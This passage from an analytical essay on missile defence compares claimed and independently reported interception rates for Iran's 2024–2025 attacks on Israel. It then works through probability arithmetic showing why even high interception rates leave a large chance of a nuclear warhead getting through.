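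This is a good objection to the idea that an attacker always needs only one success, because each stage of Stuxnet required a different kind of success. But it rests largely on a single operation whose costs are secret, and Slayton herself acknowledges that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than they spent on attacking or defending it. An attacker with that much at stake may spend heavily, so the cost of an attack does not protect the most important targets.

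### Iranian missile attacks on Israel

Attempts and failures are easier to count in missile defence. Radar tracks the launches and satellites photograph the craters, so outsiders can check some of the claims. The attacker also loses a missile with every failed attempt, whereas a burglar can return each night without such a loss.

Israel's defences have several layers. Arrow interceptors target long-range ballistic missiles, some of them above the atmosphere, while other systems and fighter aircraft target shorter-range missiles and drones. American forces helped defend against each of the attacks below. The numbers are approximate.

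| Attack | Weapons Iran fired | What the parties claimed | What others reported | Deaths in Israel and the West Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles, 120 ballistic missiles | Israel said it and its allies had stopped 99% | US officials counted at least nine missiles that hit two air bases | None |
| October 2024 | 180 ballistic missiles | Israel said it had stopped most, and Iran said 90% had hit | Satellite pictures showed more than 30 craters at one air base | 1 |
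| June 2025 | 550 ballistic missiles, 1,000 drones | Israel put its interception rate for ballistic missiles at 86% | Satellite radar images suggested that six missiles had hit five bases, which Israel had not reported | About 30 |

The interception rate for Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 depends heavily on which weapons are counted. If nine of the 320 weapons got through, the defence stopped 97%. But slow drones are much easier to shoot down than ballistic missiles, and if nine of the 120 ballistic missiles got through, the rate for those was 92.5%. US officials also said that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed at launch or crashed on the way. If only 60 reached the defences, the rate falls to 85%, close to Israel's own figure for ballistic missiles in June 2025.

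Israel and Iran both have reasons to slant their claims. Israel wants to reassure its public and deter Iran, while Iran wants to look dangerous. Israel's military censor also restricts reports of where missiles land, partly because Iran could use them to correct its aim. Even an honest count is difficult, because Israel doesn't try to stop missiles that it expects to fall on open ground. A crater may mean that the defence failed or that Israel chose to save an interceptor. If the 86% interception rate had applied to all 550 missiles, about 77 would have got through, whereas the military counted 31 hits in built-up areas.

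In June 2025 the damage was close to proportional to the number of missiles that got through. They wrecked apartment blocks and hit a hospital and an oil refinery, and about one person died for each hit in a built-up area. Stopping half of those missiles would have saved roughly half of the lives lost.

Each interception also uses up at least one interceptor, and interceptors are expensive and slow to build. An attacker with enough missiles can exhaust the defender's stock and then fire the rest unopposed. The average interception rate from the first days of a war may therefore overstate the protection later on.

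### Intercontinental missiles and a single leak

Suppose a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 incoming missiles. On average one gets through, and the chance of at least one leak is 63%. If the missiles carry conventional explosives, the defender loses a building or two instead of perhaps a hundred. If they carry nuclear warheads, there is a 63% chance of losing at least one city. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defence would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each missile.

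No existing defence against intercontinental missiles comes close to that. In 2025 the American Physical Society, the main association of US physicists, published *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a study focused on North Korea, whose arsenal is far smaller than Russia's or China's. The study group concluded that nobody had yet shown any system to be effective against a realistic intercontinental missile attack, and it expected this to remain true for the next 15 years.

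A defender can try to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases warheads or decoys. A solid-fuel missile burns for only about three minutes, so the interceptor has to start from nearby. Interceptors on satellites circle the Earth, so each one is nearly always too far away. The study group estimated that countering ten North Korean missiles launched close together would take about 16,000 space-based interceptors.

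The United States relies on 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which aim at warheads as they coast through space. They have hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 tests, which the military planned in advance. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of success, independent of the others, firing four at each of ten warheads would use 40 of the 44 and leave each warhead a 4.1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of the ten gets through would be 34%.

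The shots are probably not independent. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon decoy travels alongside a warhead at the same speed, and a decoy that fools one interceptor may well fool the other three. In the extreme case, where all four shots at a warhead succeed or fail together, each warhead has a 45% chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 99.7%.
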